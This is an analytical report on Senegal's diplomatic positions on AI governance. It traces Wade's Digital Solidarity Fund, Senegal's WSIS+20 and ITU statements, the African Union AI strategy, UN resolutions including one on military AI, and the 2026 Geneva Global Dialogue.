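# Senegal's positions on international AI governance: the African Union, the ITU, the World Summit on the Information Society, the United Nations and the Francophonie

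## Senegal at the World Summit on the Information Society and the ITU since 2003

Senegal, a French-speaking West African republic of about 18 million people, has taken part in international negotiations on digital technology since the early 2000s. Under successive presidents, its governments have argued that poorer countries should share in the technology and help make the rules for it, and they now say the same of artificial intelligence (AI). International AI governance is the loose collection of declarations, standards, panels and forums through which states try to steer how companies and governments build and use AI. Much of the debate concerns the AI divide, the gap between countries in the computing power, data, skills and connectivity needed to build and use AI.

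Five forums matter for Senegal, and almost none of their decisions on AI bind states. The African Union can adopt continental strategies, which its 55 members may follow or ignore. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology, makes binding rules on radio spectrum, but its resolutions and reports on AI are advisory. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is a UN process whose two summits, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, set goals for spreading digital technology. States have reviewed progress towards those goals since then, with the main reviews carried out by the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can create UN bodies and assign them work, but it can only make recommendations to governments. The Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), the intergovernmental organisation of French-speaking states,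 issues declarations and runs cooperation programmes.

A state can speak in these forums for itself or through a group, such as the African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement or the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. Members negotiate a group's statement, and may endorse it and add their own remarks. Endorsement shows what a government will accept, which can differ considerably from what it would have asked for alone. At the WSIS review of December 2025, the chair gave groups five minutes and single delegations three, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Senegalese experts who sit on international panels in a personal capacity speak for neither the state nor a group.

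President Bassirou Diomaye Faye, in office since April 2024, and his digital ministers, first Alioune Sall and then Samba Diouf, speak for the state. In February 2025 Faye launched their national digital strategy, the New Deal Technologique, which has twelve programmes and more than fifty projects. In his foreword to the Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique* (2025), Faye says he wants an ambitious, sovereign, just and prosperous Senegal and hopes the strategy will raise the country's standing abroad. The Government of Senegal's *20-Years SENEGAL Reporting*, the country's report to the ITU on two decades of WSIS work, lists the main targets: fully digital public services by 2030, optical fibre in every department by 2034, a sovereign national data centre, and yearly training for 100,000 people in digital skills and 5,000 certified experts in fields such as AI and cybersecurity.

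### The Digital Solidarity Fund

In February 2003, ten months before the first summit in Geneva, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed "digital solidarity" between rich and poor countries, an idea that soon became a plan for a fund. He was addressing a preparatory meeting as coordinator of digital technology for the New Partnership for Africa's Development, a programme of African governments. Wade said he dared to hope that he spoke for all the marginalised peoples of the Third World.

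ITU's 2005 article *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund* credits Wade with originating the concept. Kapya and Jaston's *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (2017) traces it to a 1996 conference in Geneva that Mali's president, Alpha Oumar Konaré, chaired with the Geneva politician Guy-Olivier Segond. African states then adopted the concept at a regional meeting in Bamako in 2002. In Kapya and Jaston's account, Wade turned an existing African position into a fund. Their account seems more likely, partly because Segond later became the Fund's president.

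In the early version described by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, consumers in North America and Europe would finance the Fund through small voluntary donations. The founders later settled on the "Geneva Principle". A city, region or government that chose to join would include a digital solidarity clause in its calls for bids for computing and telecommunications equipment and services. The winning bidder would then pay 1% of the contract's value to the Fund out of its profit margin.

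So the levy was voluntary for the public authority and compulsory for the supplier once the authority had opted in. Press accounts sometimes got this wrong: Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity* reported a 1% tax on sales of information technology in Europe, mobile phones included. The promoters, as Kapya and Jaston record, insisted that the contribution was neither a tax nor a gift. They called it an investment in future markets, and it entitled the supplier to a "Digital Solidarity" label. (A supplier could also have raised its bid by 1%, in which case the authority's own taxpayers would have paid.)

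According to APC, the United States, Japan and Western European donors resisted the Fund, arguing that governments could make better use of existing financing channels. Other sceptics doubted that anyone could manage another global fund well. Charles Geiger, then at the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, wrote in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (2009) that governments did not want a "new and administration-heavy intergovernmental fund". The Geneva summit reached no consensus and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a task force on financing, which would report before the Tunis summit.

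Wade and his allies did not wait for it. On 12 December 2003, the last day of the summit, he formed a committee with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the Italian province of Turin, and together they created the Fund outside the UN process. Geneva gave $395,000, Lyon €368,000 and Senegal $500,000, the largest of the three sums. The Fund was a private foundation under Swiss law and opened on 14 March 2005. Further pledges at the opening included €500,000 from Nigeria, $500,000 from Algeria and €300,000 from France, which thus departed from the position of the other large donors.

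In November 2005, the Tunis summit welcomed the Fund in paragraph 28 of its final text as "an innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature" that would complement existing ones. Every member state thus recognised Wade's initiative without taking on any obligation. ITU's *Prix UIT de la société mondiale de l'information* (2006) lists Wade, as the Fund's "father", among the laureates of an ITU prize.

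The Fund meant to spend 60% of its money in the least developed countries, 30% in other developing countries and the rest in transition and developed economies. Its projects included telemedicine, distance teaching, reusing second-hand computers and handling electronic waste. The Fund never had much to spend. Kapya and Jaston give an estimate of $6.4 million raised in close to four years. Daniel Pimienta, who represented Latin American civil society on the Fund's board, put the total at about €6 million in the April 2009 message to which Geiger was replying.

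Those totals suggest that the 1% clause raised very little money. The founders' contributions and the pledges in the ITU article come to about €5 million, if each donor that the article groups together at €300,000 promised that sum separately. If they all paid, every other source combined brought in roughly €1 million over the Fund's whole life. At 1%, that corresponds to contracts worth €100 million, a very small part of what European public authorities spend on equipment. The city of Geneva applied the clause from January 2005, and the Swiss town of Delémont promised to. Because the scheme was voluntary, the founders could go ahead without the sceptics, but most governments in the North, the largest buyers, never joined. Kapya and Jaston name their absence, together with the non-binding design, as the main cause of the collapse.

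The foundation's costs added to its problems. Geiger thought it was a mistake to base the foundation in Geneva, where it paid Swiss salaries in Swiss francs, and noted that the secretariat had spent heavily on administration and on publicizing the 1% principle, without much success.

By late 2008, according to Pimienta, Wade himself and the Fund's new president no longer trusted the 1% principle. They complained about the secretary general's management and wanted to move the Fund to Africa, where it would manage projects. A "stormy" general assembly in Lyon on 25 November reached no agreement. A second assembly, in Bamako on 27 January 2009, ordered an independent audit and put Wade in charge of commissioning it and of managing the interim period. It postponed a decision on his bid to take over the Fund to a last assembly, due before 27 May. By mid-April the audit had apparently not started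 and the Fund had nearly run out of cash.

Kapya and Jaston, relying on an online petition, date the official closure of the secretariat to 26 January 2009, the day before the Bamako meeting. At most, that is when the office stopped work, since the foundation still had a board and a little cash in April and dissolved later in 2009.

### The twenty-year report

Senegal still cites the Fund in its diplomacy. The government's twenty-year report says that the country "gained international recognition" in 2003 by initiating the Fund and lists the Fund first among the backers of Senegal's digital projects, but does not mention that it failed.

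The report's other claims are mostly about coverage and services: 4G networks that reach about 99% of the country, internet penetration above 88%, a digital university with more than 65,000 students, and 49 community centres that combine a local radio station with internet access. These figures need some care because the report is inconsistent. It gives the length of the national fibre backbone as more than 12,000 km in one chapter and 4,470 km in another, and it dates the New Deal Technologique to both February 2025 and 2023. The executive summary lists a digital ethics charter, a national cybersecurity centre and a sovereign investment fund as achievements, but the later chapters present all three as plans. The later chapters are probably more accurate, since they are more specific and less flattering.

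The report states that Senegal has no national framework for the ethics of AI or algorithms, and no mechanism to prevent mass surveillance or algorithmic discrimination. It adds that AI trainers are scarce, and that developers and policymakers know too little about the ethical problems. The status of the national AI strategy is unclear, because one chapter says Senegal adopted it in 2023 and another lists it as "ongoing".

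Senegal plans a charter on digital ethics that would cover AI, personal data, surveillance and automated systems, along with an independent ethics committee. It also plans a body of text in Wolof, Pulaar, Serer and other national languages that developers could use to train African language models. SENUM SA, the state's digital company, already works on such language resources with local partners GalSen AI and JANGAT. The language work is meant to help people who do not read French, because many public services barely use the national languages and so shut them out.

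The government wants Senegal to become a regional hub for AI, to use digital technology for South-South cooperation and "strategic influence", and to take an active part in global digital governance. It points to its seat on the ITU Council and its chairmanship of the West African assembly of telecommunications regulators. The report does not specify what the government wants global rules on AI to contain. It does acknowledge difficulty in incorporating the results of international cooperation into national policy, poor coordination on digital matters with Senegal's representations abroad, and "excessive dependency on certain donors". The poor coordination may help explain why Senegal said so little about AI when the review reached New York.

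### The WSIS+20 meeting

The General Assembly held its twenty-year review, known as WSIS+20, on 16 and 17 December 2025. Senegal spoke on the first afternoon. It aligned itself with Iraq's statement on behalf of the G77 and China, then spent its three minutes mainly on domestic progress and the New Deal Technologique.

The first half of the speech follows the executive summary of the country report almost clause by clause. However, in recalling 2003, it leaves out the Digital Solidarity Fund, which the report mentions, and cites only a commitment to a digital society that is "fair, inclusive, and geared towards sustainable development". The delegation listed two of the three doubtful achievements, the cybersecurity centre and the investment fund, as progress already made, but about a minute later it also listed a cybersecurity centre among the things to come. It presented the third, the ethics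 charter, only as a plan.

The delegation mentioned AI twice, according to the transcript that Digital Watch published. It said that Senegal would adopt a charter covering AI, personal data and surveillance, along with an independent ethics committee. In its closing sentence, it named AI among the tools that bring people closer together and help meet the challenges of sustainable development. It proposed no international rule, institution or fund for AI and did not raise the AI divide.

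Demands of that sort appear instead in the group statement, which Iraq delivered. Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025) summarises it as calling for more international cooperation and technology transfer to narrow digital divides, and for respect for national sovereignty in digital governance. Iraq also objected to sanctions that restrict access to technology. Senegal endorsed the statement, but that does not show that it had pressed for any of these points.

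Other developing countries used their three minutes to raise specific concerns or make requests. Pakistan warned about the concentration of AI infrastructure and computing power in a few hands. Bangladesh asked for a fellowship to train government officials in AI. Algeria, which spoke straight after Senegal and endorsed the same group statement, called for predictable long-term financing and for a new generation of experts who could take part in global digital governance. Senegal made no requests of its own and did not explain why in its speech, though it may have been content to leave them to the group. The next day, 17 December, the OIF, of which Senegal is a member, told the Assembly that more than 80% of AI training data comes from a single language (Digital Watch, *Morning session*, 2025). This concern is close to the language plans in Senegal's own report.

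The Assembly adopted the outcome document, resolution 80/173, without a vote on 17 December. Four of its paragraphs deal with AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) these are:

- Paragraph 84 notes the approach to AI in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.
- Paragraph 85 encourages partnerships on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment they lack. It mentions training programmes and access to open models, open training data and computing power, and it commits states to use existing mechanisms to "bridge artificial intelligence divides".
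- Paragraph 86 asks a working group of UN agencies to map existing training efforts on AI and fill the gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials, and to report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026.
- Paragraph 87 notes the creation of a UN scientific panel on AI and welcomes the Global Dialogue.

Only paragraph 86 assigns a task with a deadline, and states found even that hard to agree on. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some states backed the mapping and the fellowship as a way to build AI skills, while others feared they would duplicate existing work. Donors raised a similar objection to Wade's fund in 2003.

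The resolution says far more than Senegal's speech about sharing AI between countries and much less about the national ethics bodies that the delegation described. The passage closest to Senegal's older argument about rule-making is in the introduction. Paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Document final de la réunion de haut niveau de l’Assemblée générale* (2025), in the draft that the Assembly's president tabled on 16 December, acknowledges that financial, technical and institutional obstacles keep governments in many developing countries from participating fully in international digital governance, but the paragraph itself offers no remedy.

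On financing, the Assembly ended up close to the Geneva summit's position, again opting for a study. Paragraph 67 of the resolution invites the ITU to form an internal task force, "within existing resources", to assess the gaps in digital financing and report in 2027. The G77 had pushed on this subject, and the Philippines, one of its coordinators in the negotiations, listed stronger financial mechanisms among the group's main concerns. The WSIS Forum's *Sustainable financing for digital development* (2026) reports that financing was described at a session of the ITU's annual WSIS meeting in June 2026 as one of the most contested and least resolved issues of the negotiation.

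Wade's fund is still sometimes mentioned in that debate. IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026) records that Yu Ping Chan of the UN Development Programme brought it up at a WSIS+20 side event while discussing which financing mechanisms had succeeded and which had not.

### The ITU contribution of August 2026

Senegal has been more specific about AI in the ITU's technical work. In August 2026 it submitted a paper to a study group of the ITU's development arm, for a working meeting on 7 October. Such groups use countries' experience to write guidance for members, so a contribution is more like a case study than a proposed rule. The ITU publishes an abstract of the paper but restricts the full text to registered users.

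The abstract of the Government of Senegal's *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026) describes a three-part approach. The governance part consists of the national AI strategy, now dated 2023 to 2028; membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that Senegal says it was the first African country to join; and a national internet governance forum for consulting people outside government. The strategy predates Faye's presidency, so the new government has kept its predecessor's framework, at least on AI.

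The infrastructure part is the most concrete. A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar has developed SENEGAL-AI, an architecture for offering large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a service. It is described as multi-tenant, meaning that several institutions can share one installation while each keeps its data separate. It relies on Taouey, a supercomputer at the national computing centre CINERI, and is intended to let Senegalese institutions use such models on equipment inside the country. The third part covers related applied research and training.

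The government presents the whole system as a "replicable model" for developing countries that want digital sovereignty in AI "with limited resources". In 2003, by contrast, Senegal asked richer countries to pay for access. Whether other countries could copy the system depends on what it costs to run, how many users one supercomputer can serve, and which language models it runs. The abstract omits all three. The choice of models matters most for the claim to sovereignty, since a service can run on Senegalese hardware and still depend on models that foreign companies trained.

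## Senegal and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, 2022 to 2026

The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and has fifteen areas of action, from the use of AI in farming and schools to Africa's part in global negotiations. As a member, Senegal shared in the decision. The evidence that Senegal shaped the text is thin and rests almost entirely on one academic.

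The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) traces its origins to 2019, when the AU committee of communications ministers asked member states to form a working group on AI and study a common African stance. From 2022, AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, worked with African experts on a white paper about AI. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, prepared the strategy. The ministers' committee approved a conceptual framework in November 2023, and the Executive Council then told the Commission to speed up the drafting. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft ready for validation in May. Ministers considered it in June, a month before the Accra session.

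This chronology leaves out the white paper, but AUDA-NEPAD sat on the task force that guided the Commission, so ideas could easily have passed from one text to the other.

### Seydina Moussa Ndiaye and the drafting

Senegal's documented link to the strategy is Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a senior lecturer at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University and one of the 38 members of the UN's advisory body on AI. A January 2024 UN News interview, *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, says he was helping the AU draft its "Pan-African Strategy on AI". An undated biography from the Brussels think tank CERRE, *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye*, says instead that he was an AU expert for the "Pan African White Paper on AI".

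Both may describe the same work. If CERRE is right and the white paper was a separate project, Ndiaye contributed to a text that the strategy does not list among its sources. The strategy's acknowledgements do not name him, but they also thank unnamed "African experts from AU Member States".

Ndiaye has close ties to the Senegalese state. According to CERRE, he coordinated the purchase of the Taouey supercomputer, sits on the board of the state digital company SENUM SA and helped the government design its AI and data strategies. Neither source says that the government sent him to the AU or that he spoke for it there.

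There is no record of the Senegalese government taking part in drafting the strategy, which credits no Senegalese ministry and mentions no Senegalese proposal. This is only weak evidence that the government was not involved, because the acknowledgements list AU departments, regional bodies and UN agencies but no ministry from any country. A Senegalese official could have commented in April or June without being mentioned. The strategy does use Senegal as an example, in an annex that lists it as one of only six African countries with a stand-alone national AI strategy, alongside Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda.

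### "Digital colonization" and the strategy's answer

Ndiaye told UN News that the biggest threat AI posed to Africa was colonization. He argued that multinationals own most of the data generated in Africa and keep their infrastructure outside the continent, where most African AI experts also work. He said large AI companies could therefore impose their products everywhere and leave no room for local ones. He also feared that weak regulation would let outsiders use Africans as guinea pigs, especially for technologies that combine AI with biotechnology, though he gave no example. But he thought international help could speed up the growth of African start-ups, and that AI could ease the shortage of health workers and make African cultures better known.

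The strategy shares much of this diagnosis. It says that "a handful of companies" now hold most of the data on Africa's population, and warns that AI developed elsewhere may undermine national sovereignty. But it also attributes part of the problem to African public bodies and firms, which keep most of their own data closed or lack the means to manage it. It proposes national and regional data pools, open government data and data sharing across African borders, with protection for personal data.

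Opening up data could strengthen the foreign companies that worry Ndiaye unless local firms and computing power also grow. Those companies can use open data too, and are often better equipped to do so. According to the strategy, Africa had only 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023.

On industry, the strategy's "Local First" principle calls for African solutions to African problems, built by local talent, and it proposes a fund and awards for start-ups. The strategy also seeks money and technology from foreign companies, including those that profit from data generated by African users. Senegal's position and the strategy are closest on skills. The strategy calls for AI teaching from primary school to the workplace and for public policies that keep experts in Africa. It lists the brain drain as one reason for Africa's weak representation in global talks, because many of the African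 experts who attend them work abroad.

This overlap does not prove that Ndiaye influenced the text. Worries about data, foreign dependence and the loss of talent were already common in African policy debates, and ministers had approved the strategy's framework two months before his interview. He may have been describing a consensus he had helped to form, or one he only shared.

### What the strategy asks of Senegal

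The strategy gives member states "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out. In its first phase, 2025 and 2026, they are supposed to set up governance frameworks, write national AI strategies, raise money and build skills. The AU should create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028.

Senegal met the AU's most basic demand, a national AI strategy, before the AU made it. The OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes a plan to 2028 that the communications ministry published in 2023. The plan contains 52 actions under six headings, one of which is to make Senegal a West African hub for AI. It would train about 90,000 people in data science and AI by 2028, from students to senior decision-makers. It also provides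 for a national research institute, public funding for start-ups, a shared store of public and private data, a governance body and an ethics committee. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess the impact of those systems.

Progress on these promises is hard to establish. The plan set a deadline of the end of 2025 for a national AI cluster of researchers, companies, investors and public authorities. In the OECD entry submitted in April 2026, Senegal's own contact point did not say whether the cluster existed and reported that nobody had evaluated the strategy. The ethics committee was still only planned when Senegal addressed the UN General Assembly in December 2025. Progress is clearest in computing, with Taouey and the language-model service designed to run on it.

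The national plan also differs from the continental one on regulation. The AU calls the full application of existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, a crucial first step. Senegal's plan criticises the country's laws for being more than a decade old, taking too little account of AI ethics and protecting too much at the expense of innovation. These criticisms are compatible, but a government that acts on the last one could weaken safeguards. The plan was written to serve the Plan Sénégal Émergent, the development programme of the previous president, Macky Sall, rather than the New Deal Technologique.

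### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, published the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in July 2026. According to the Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, it turned international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, into indicators. It then hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on government policy, the work of civil society and general enabling conditions. The indicators cover public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and safety. This edition distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out.

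In *Gouvernance de l'IA en Afrique de l'Ouest*, an article for the Senegalese news site PressAfrik, Camara (2026) reports that Senegal scored 31.22 out of 100.

| Country or group | Score | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 45.93 | 38 |
| Ghana | 38.43 | 56 |
| Benin | 37.01 | 59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 35.18 | 64 |
| Senegal | 31.22 | 74 |
| World average | about 35 | |
| Global South average | 27 | |
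| African average | 21.79 | |

Senegal does better than most of Africa but trails four of its West African neighbours, which is awkward for a country that wants to lead the region on AI. Camara gave a more favourable account in an earlier article, *Indice mondial sur l'IA responsable*, which described a "trio" of Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as dominating the ranking but overlooked Ghana and Benin. The article also gives Côte d'Ivoire 39.33 points, which cannot be right for a country ranked below Ghana.

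Small gaps in the table probably mean little, since each country's evidence came from one expert. The index is also an imperfect test of the AU strategy, because its data cover November 2023 to September 2025 and so include only nine months of the first phase. (Nor is it wholly independent of the strategy: Rachel Adams, who founded the Center, is among the contributors whom the AU thanks.)

A separate index of governments' readiness for AI also places Senegal in the middle. Senegal came fourth in its region in the 2023 edition, which the AU strategy cites. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* puts it 97th in the world and ninth in Africa in the 2025 edition. It ranks seventh without North Africa, which the 2023 regional ranking seems to have excluded. Senegal has apparently fallen relative to other countries in its region, though changes in the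 index's method may account for some of this.

AI regulation is weak across Africa. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the African indicators in the responsible AI index have no legal or policy framework, and that fully binding rules cover less than 5%. According to Le360, the index report explains this by differences in governments' administrative, technical and financial capacity more than in their political will. This is consistent with the shortage of AI trainers that Senegal reported to the ITU.

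### From Kigali to Dakar

A summit in Kigali in April 2025 produced the next continental text, the Africa Declaration on AI. The declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, roughly ten thousand times what Wade's Digital Solidarity Fund had raised. Senegal's endorsement of the declaration is unconfirmed, and no separate Senegalese statement is on record.

Senegal seems to give African texts little weight when it presents its AI policy abroad. In the abstract of its August 2026 paper for the ITU, the Government of Senegal mentions neither the Continental AI Strategy nor the Kigali declaration, though abstracts are short and the full paper may mention both.

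Senegalese politicians have been more vocal about African AI rules at meetings in Dakar. From 16 to 18 September 2026, the National Assembly hosted a workshop on AI regulation for members of parliament from Senegal, Benin and Burkina Faso. *Aliou Sène appelle à une régulation africaine de l'IA à Dakar* (Ba, 2026) also lists Côte d'Ivoire. *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (allAfrica, 2026), an article from the daily Le Soleil, does not, but it identifies the advocacy group Niyel as the organiser and mentions officials from ministries, AUDA-NEPAD and the West African bloc ECOWAS.

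At a workshop, Aliou Sène, the deputy who chairs the Assembly's committee on communications, called for African regulation based on regional cooperation, protection of citizens and support for innovation. He also urged his colleagues to understand AI before legislating on it. His call did not commit the government, and he did not specify whether he wanted one African law, similar national laws or a looser arrangement. The participants had the narrower task of comparing their countries' laws with regional frameworks, finding the gaps and drafting recommendations.

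Senegal's justice minister, Moussa Sarr, spoke for the host government in Dakar on 12 October 2026, when the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, opened its 89th ordinary session. According to *Le pays appelle à une réflexion sur l'adaptation du système de protection* (2026), a news agency report carried by allAfrica, Sarr called for reflection on how to adapt regulation and human rights protection to AI and social media. He insisted that Africa help devise the answers, in line with its own realities and values.

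Of these episodes, Sarr's speech is the clearest statement of a national position within an AU forum. It was also very general, and he did not propose a treaty, a new body or a deadline. In a 2021 resolution, the Commission had already asked states to keep AI under human control and promised a study on standards, so the reflection Sarr wanted had begun five years earlier. He said that a system of rights protection should be judged by what it changes in people's lives rather than by its number of texts, and he urged states to carry out the decisions of African human rights bodies.

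### Common texts and national differences

Critics say that African positions on AI remain fragmented. At a March 2026 workshop described by AFD, the French development agency, countries reported different kinds of progress. South Africa and Benin had passed data protection laws, while Senegal and Egypt were building infrastructure and bringing AI into education. Participants asked for closer regional cooperation to pool their expertise. Regional institutions are also divided. Burkina Faso, whose deputies came to Dakar in September, left ECOWAS in January 2025.

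Africa now has five common texts relevant to AI governance: the Continental AI Strategy, the Kigali declaration, the 2021 human rights resolution, an AU framework on data policy and the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. They are good evidence that African states can agree on principles, but weaker evidence that they act on them. Only the Malabo Convention is binding, and it took nine years to enter into force. The Global Center on AI Governance found that only 21% of the AI policy measures it documented in Africa were legally enforceable.

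The AU strategy states that Africa has a limited presence in global talks on AI, and attributes this to travel costs, poor information and a lack of technical training. It calls for the AU Commission to coordinate the member states and hold workshops where they can agree on common positions before major international meetings. It also includes plans for an African index of AI readiness to monitor each country's progress.

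## Senegal at the United Nations and in the new AI organisations, 2024 to 2026

African states hold more than a quarter of the seats in the UN General Assembly, which began working seriously on AI in 2024. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four main texts on the civilian uses of AI.

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on cooperation in capacity-building. The two overlap a good deal, since both urge states to help developing countries gain access to AI. The American text has more on safeguards and human rights, while the Chinese text calls for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries, which is relevant to American limits on the export of advanced chips.

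In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI, on which Seydina Moussa Ndiaye served in a personal capacity, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a network of capacity-building centres and a global fund for AI. On 22 September the Assembly adopted the third text, the Global Digital Compact, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, states agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. On the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

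Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind governments. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI every year. The dialogue is open to all member states and meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The Assembly adopted all four texts without a vote, so there is no roll call from which to judge how strongly any one member supported them. The closest thing to a contest was over the Pact, when Russia proposed a late amendment on non-interference in domestic affairs. Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. The African Group, which includes Senegal, thus helped to get the Compact adopted, though the dispute had little to do with AI.

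### President Faye's speeches

Senegal's president says little or nothing about AI in his speech to the Assembly each September. In *Discours de SEM Bassirou Diomaye Diakhar Faye*, delivered three days after the adoption of the Compact, President Faye (2024) mentioned neither AI nor any other digital technology. He asked for a larger African role in the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for fairer trade and taxation, and for a just energy transition. He also said that no nation should impose its practices or values on others as universal norms, a principle that could easily extend to the ethics of AI.

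The following year, Faye again did not mention AI in *Allocution de S.E.M. Bassirou Diomaye Diakhar Faye*, a month after the Assembly had set up the Panel and the Dialogue. He came a little closer to the subject than the year before, warning of an arms race that now included cyberspace. He also wanted governments to carry out the Pact for the Future and other agreements so that more people would have health care, water, food, education, energy and digital access.

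The omission would have been more noticeable by September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres opened that year's debate by placing AI at the heart of global power relations and said it was advancing faster than governments could master its risks, according to allAfrica's *« L'IA change effectivement la donne », affirme António Guterres* (2026). *Sahel, terrorisme, climat, crise sanitaire* (Ndongo, 2026) reports that two days later Faye warned of the risks of the arms race, new technologies and the conquest of outer space. "New technologies" may well have included AI. *Bassirou Diomaye Faye appelle à un sursaut collectif* (Sakho, 2026), which summarises the speech, lists wars, terrorism, health crises, inequality and climate, but not AI.

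Faye also spoke that week for the West African bloc ECOWAS, which he chaired, at a high-level meeting on the Pact for the Future. Leral's *Diplomatie et gouvernance globale* (2026) dates the meeting to 22 September. He spoke about development finance, the digital transition and peace, according to allAfrica's *Le président sénégalais Bassirou Diomaye Faye a conquis la tribune mondiale* (2026), an admiring opinion piece. He was presenting the bloc's position, and "digital transition" is a broad term. Senegal's diplomats and ministers have made its more specific statements on AI.

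### Binding rules for military AI

Senegal made its firmest demand in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 do not cover military uses of AI, which the Assembly addressed separately in resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024.

In the committee's general debate of 8 to 17 October 2025, Senegal endorsed the statements that Guinea-Bissau made for the African Group and Indonesia for the Non-Aligned Movement. *Déclaration de la délégation du Sénégal* (Représentation permanente du Sénégal auprès des Nations Unies, 2025) added that AI and lethal autonomous weapons were developing quickly while inclusive talks on governing them took a long time. (Such weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.) Senegal therefore supported "all initiatives" to draft legally binding norms that would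 keep every weapon, whatever its technology, subject to universal principles of responsibility and humanity.

The committee then held a thematic debate from 21 to 30 October. Senegal again endorsed the two groups' statements, with Nigeria now speaking for the African Group, and added some points in its national capacity. AI was the first of these in the mission's *Déclaration de la délégation du Sénégal sur les autres questions de désarmement* (2025). The delegation welcomed progress towards a common understanding of how AI affects peace and security. It asked for a better shared grasp of the risks of military use and for inclusive governance of AI. It then repeated its sentence about binding norms almost word for word, this time applying it to the responsible military use of AI.

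This is a national position, and it is stronger than anything Senegal has said about civilian AI, but it is vague. Senegal supported all initiatives without choosing between them, and its delegation named no treaty, negotiating forum or use of AI that it wanted to prohibit. Its wording is compatible with both a ban on autonomous weapons and a much weaker duty to review new weapons before use. The phrase "responsible use" also implies that armies will use AI.

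Most of the second statement dealt with cybersecurity, on which Senegal was more precise and practical than it was on AI. It regretted that a new permanent UN mechanism lacked a group on how international law applies to cyber operations. It hoped for further talks on a voluntary UN fund for capacity-building. It also urged other developing countries to assess their security, list their needs and write national positions on international law.

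Senegal prefers binding rules for AI weapons, but for civilian AI its digital minister asked in 2026 for cooperation that would be "concrete, voluntary and inclusive". The difference makes some sense, because a country with few means of building AI weapons gains from legal limits on those who can build them. For civilian AI, Senegal mostly wants money, training and computing power, which no UN body can compel anyone to provide.

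### The Geneva Dialogue, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening, mentions thousands of participants, about 1,600 written contributions and four thematic clusters. The co-chairs write a summary of the Dialogue, and governments do not negotiate a final text.

Senegal had two roles. On the first day its digital minister, Samba Diouf, co-chaired the session on AI divides with Jovan Kurbalija, who directs DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats and runs Digital Watch. The session's subject also included capacity-building, access and "digital foundations" (Ndongo, 2026, *Dialogue mondial sur l'IA*). Diouf warned that inequality would worsen if access to the technology stayed concentrated, and he asked for universal and equitable access. He wanted developing countries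 to design and adapt their own AI tools as well as use existing ones, and he tied this ambition to the New Deal Technologique.

According to *Gouvernance mondiale de l'IA* (Gueye, 2026), speakers broadly agreed that inequality in AI is a problem of development as well as technology. Several noted that a few countries and companies hold most of the data centres, reliable energy and fast networks that AI depends on. Gueye, writing in the state-owned daily Le Soleil, says that Senegal was central to the day's discussions. That is generous, since Senegal co-chaired only one session. But that session was the closest to what Senegal has wanted since 2003, and co-chairing it was a much more visible role than its three minutes at the WSIS+20 meeting seven months earlier.

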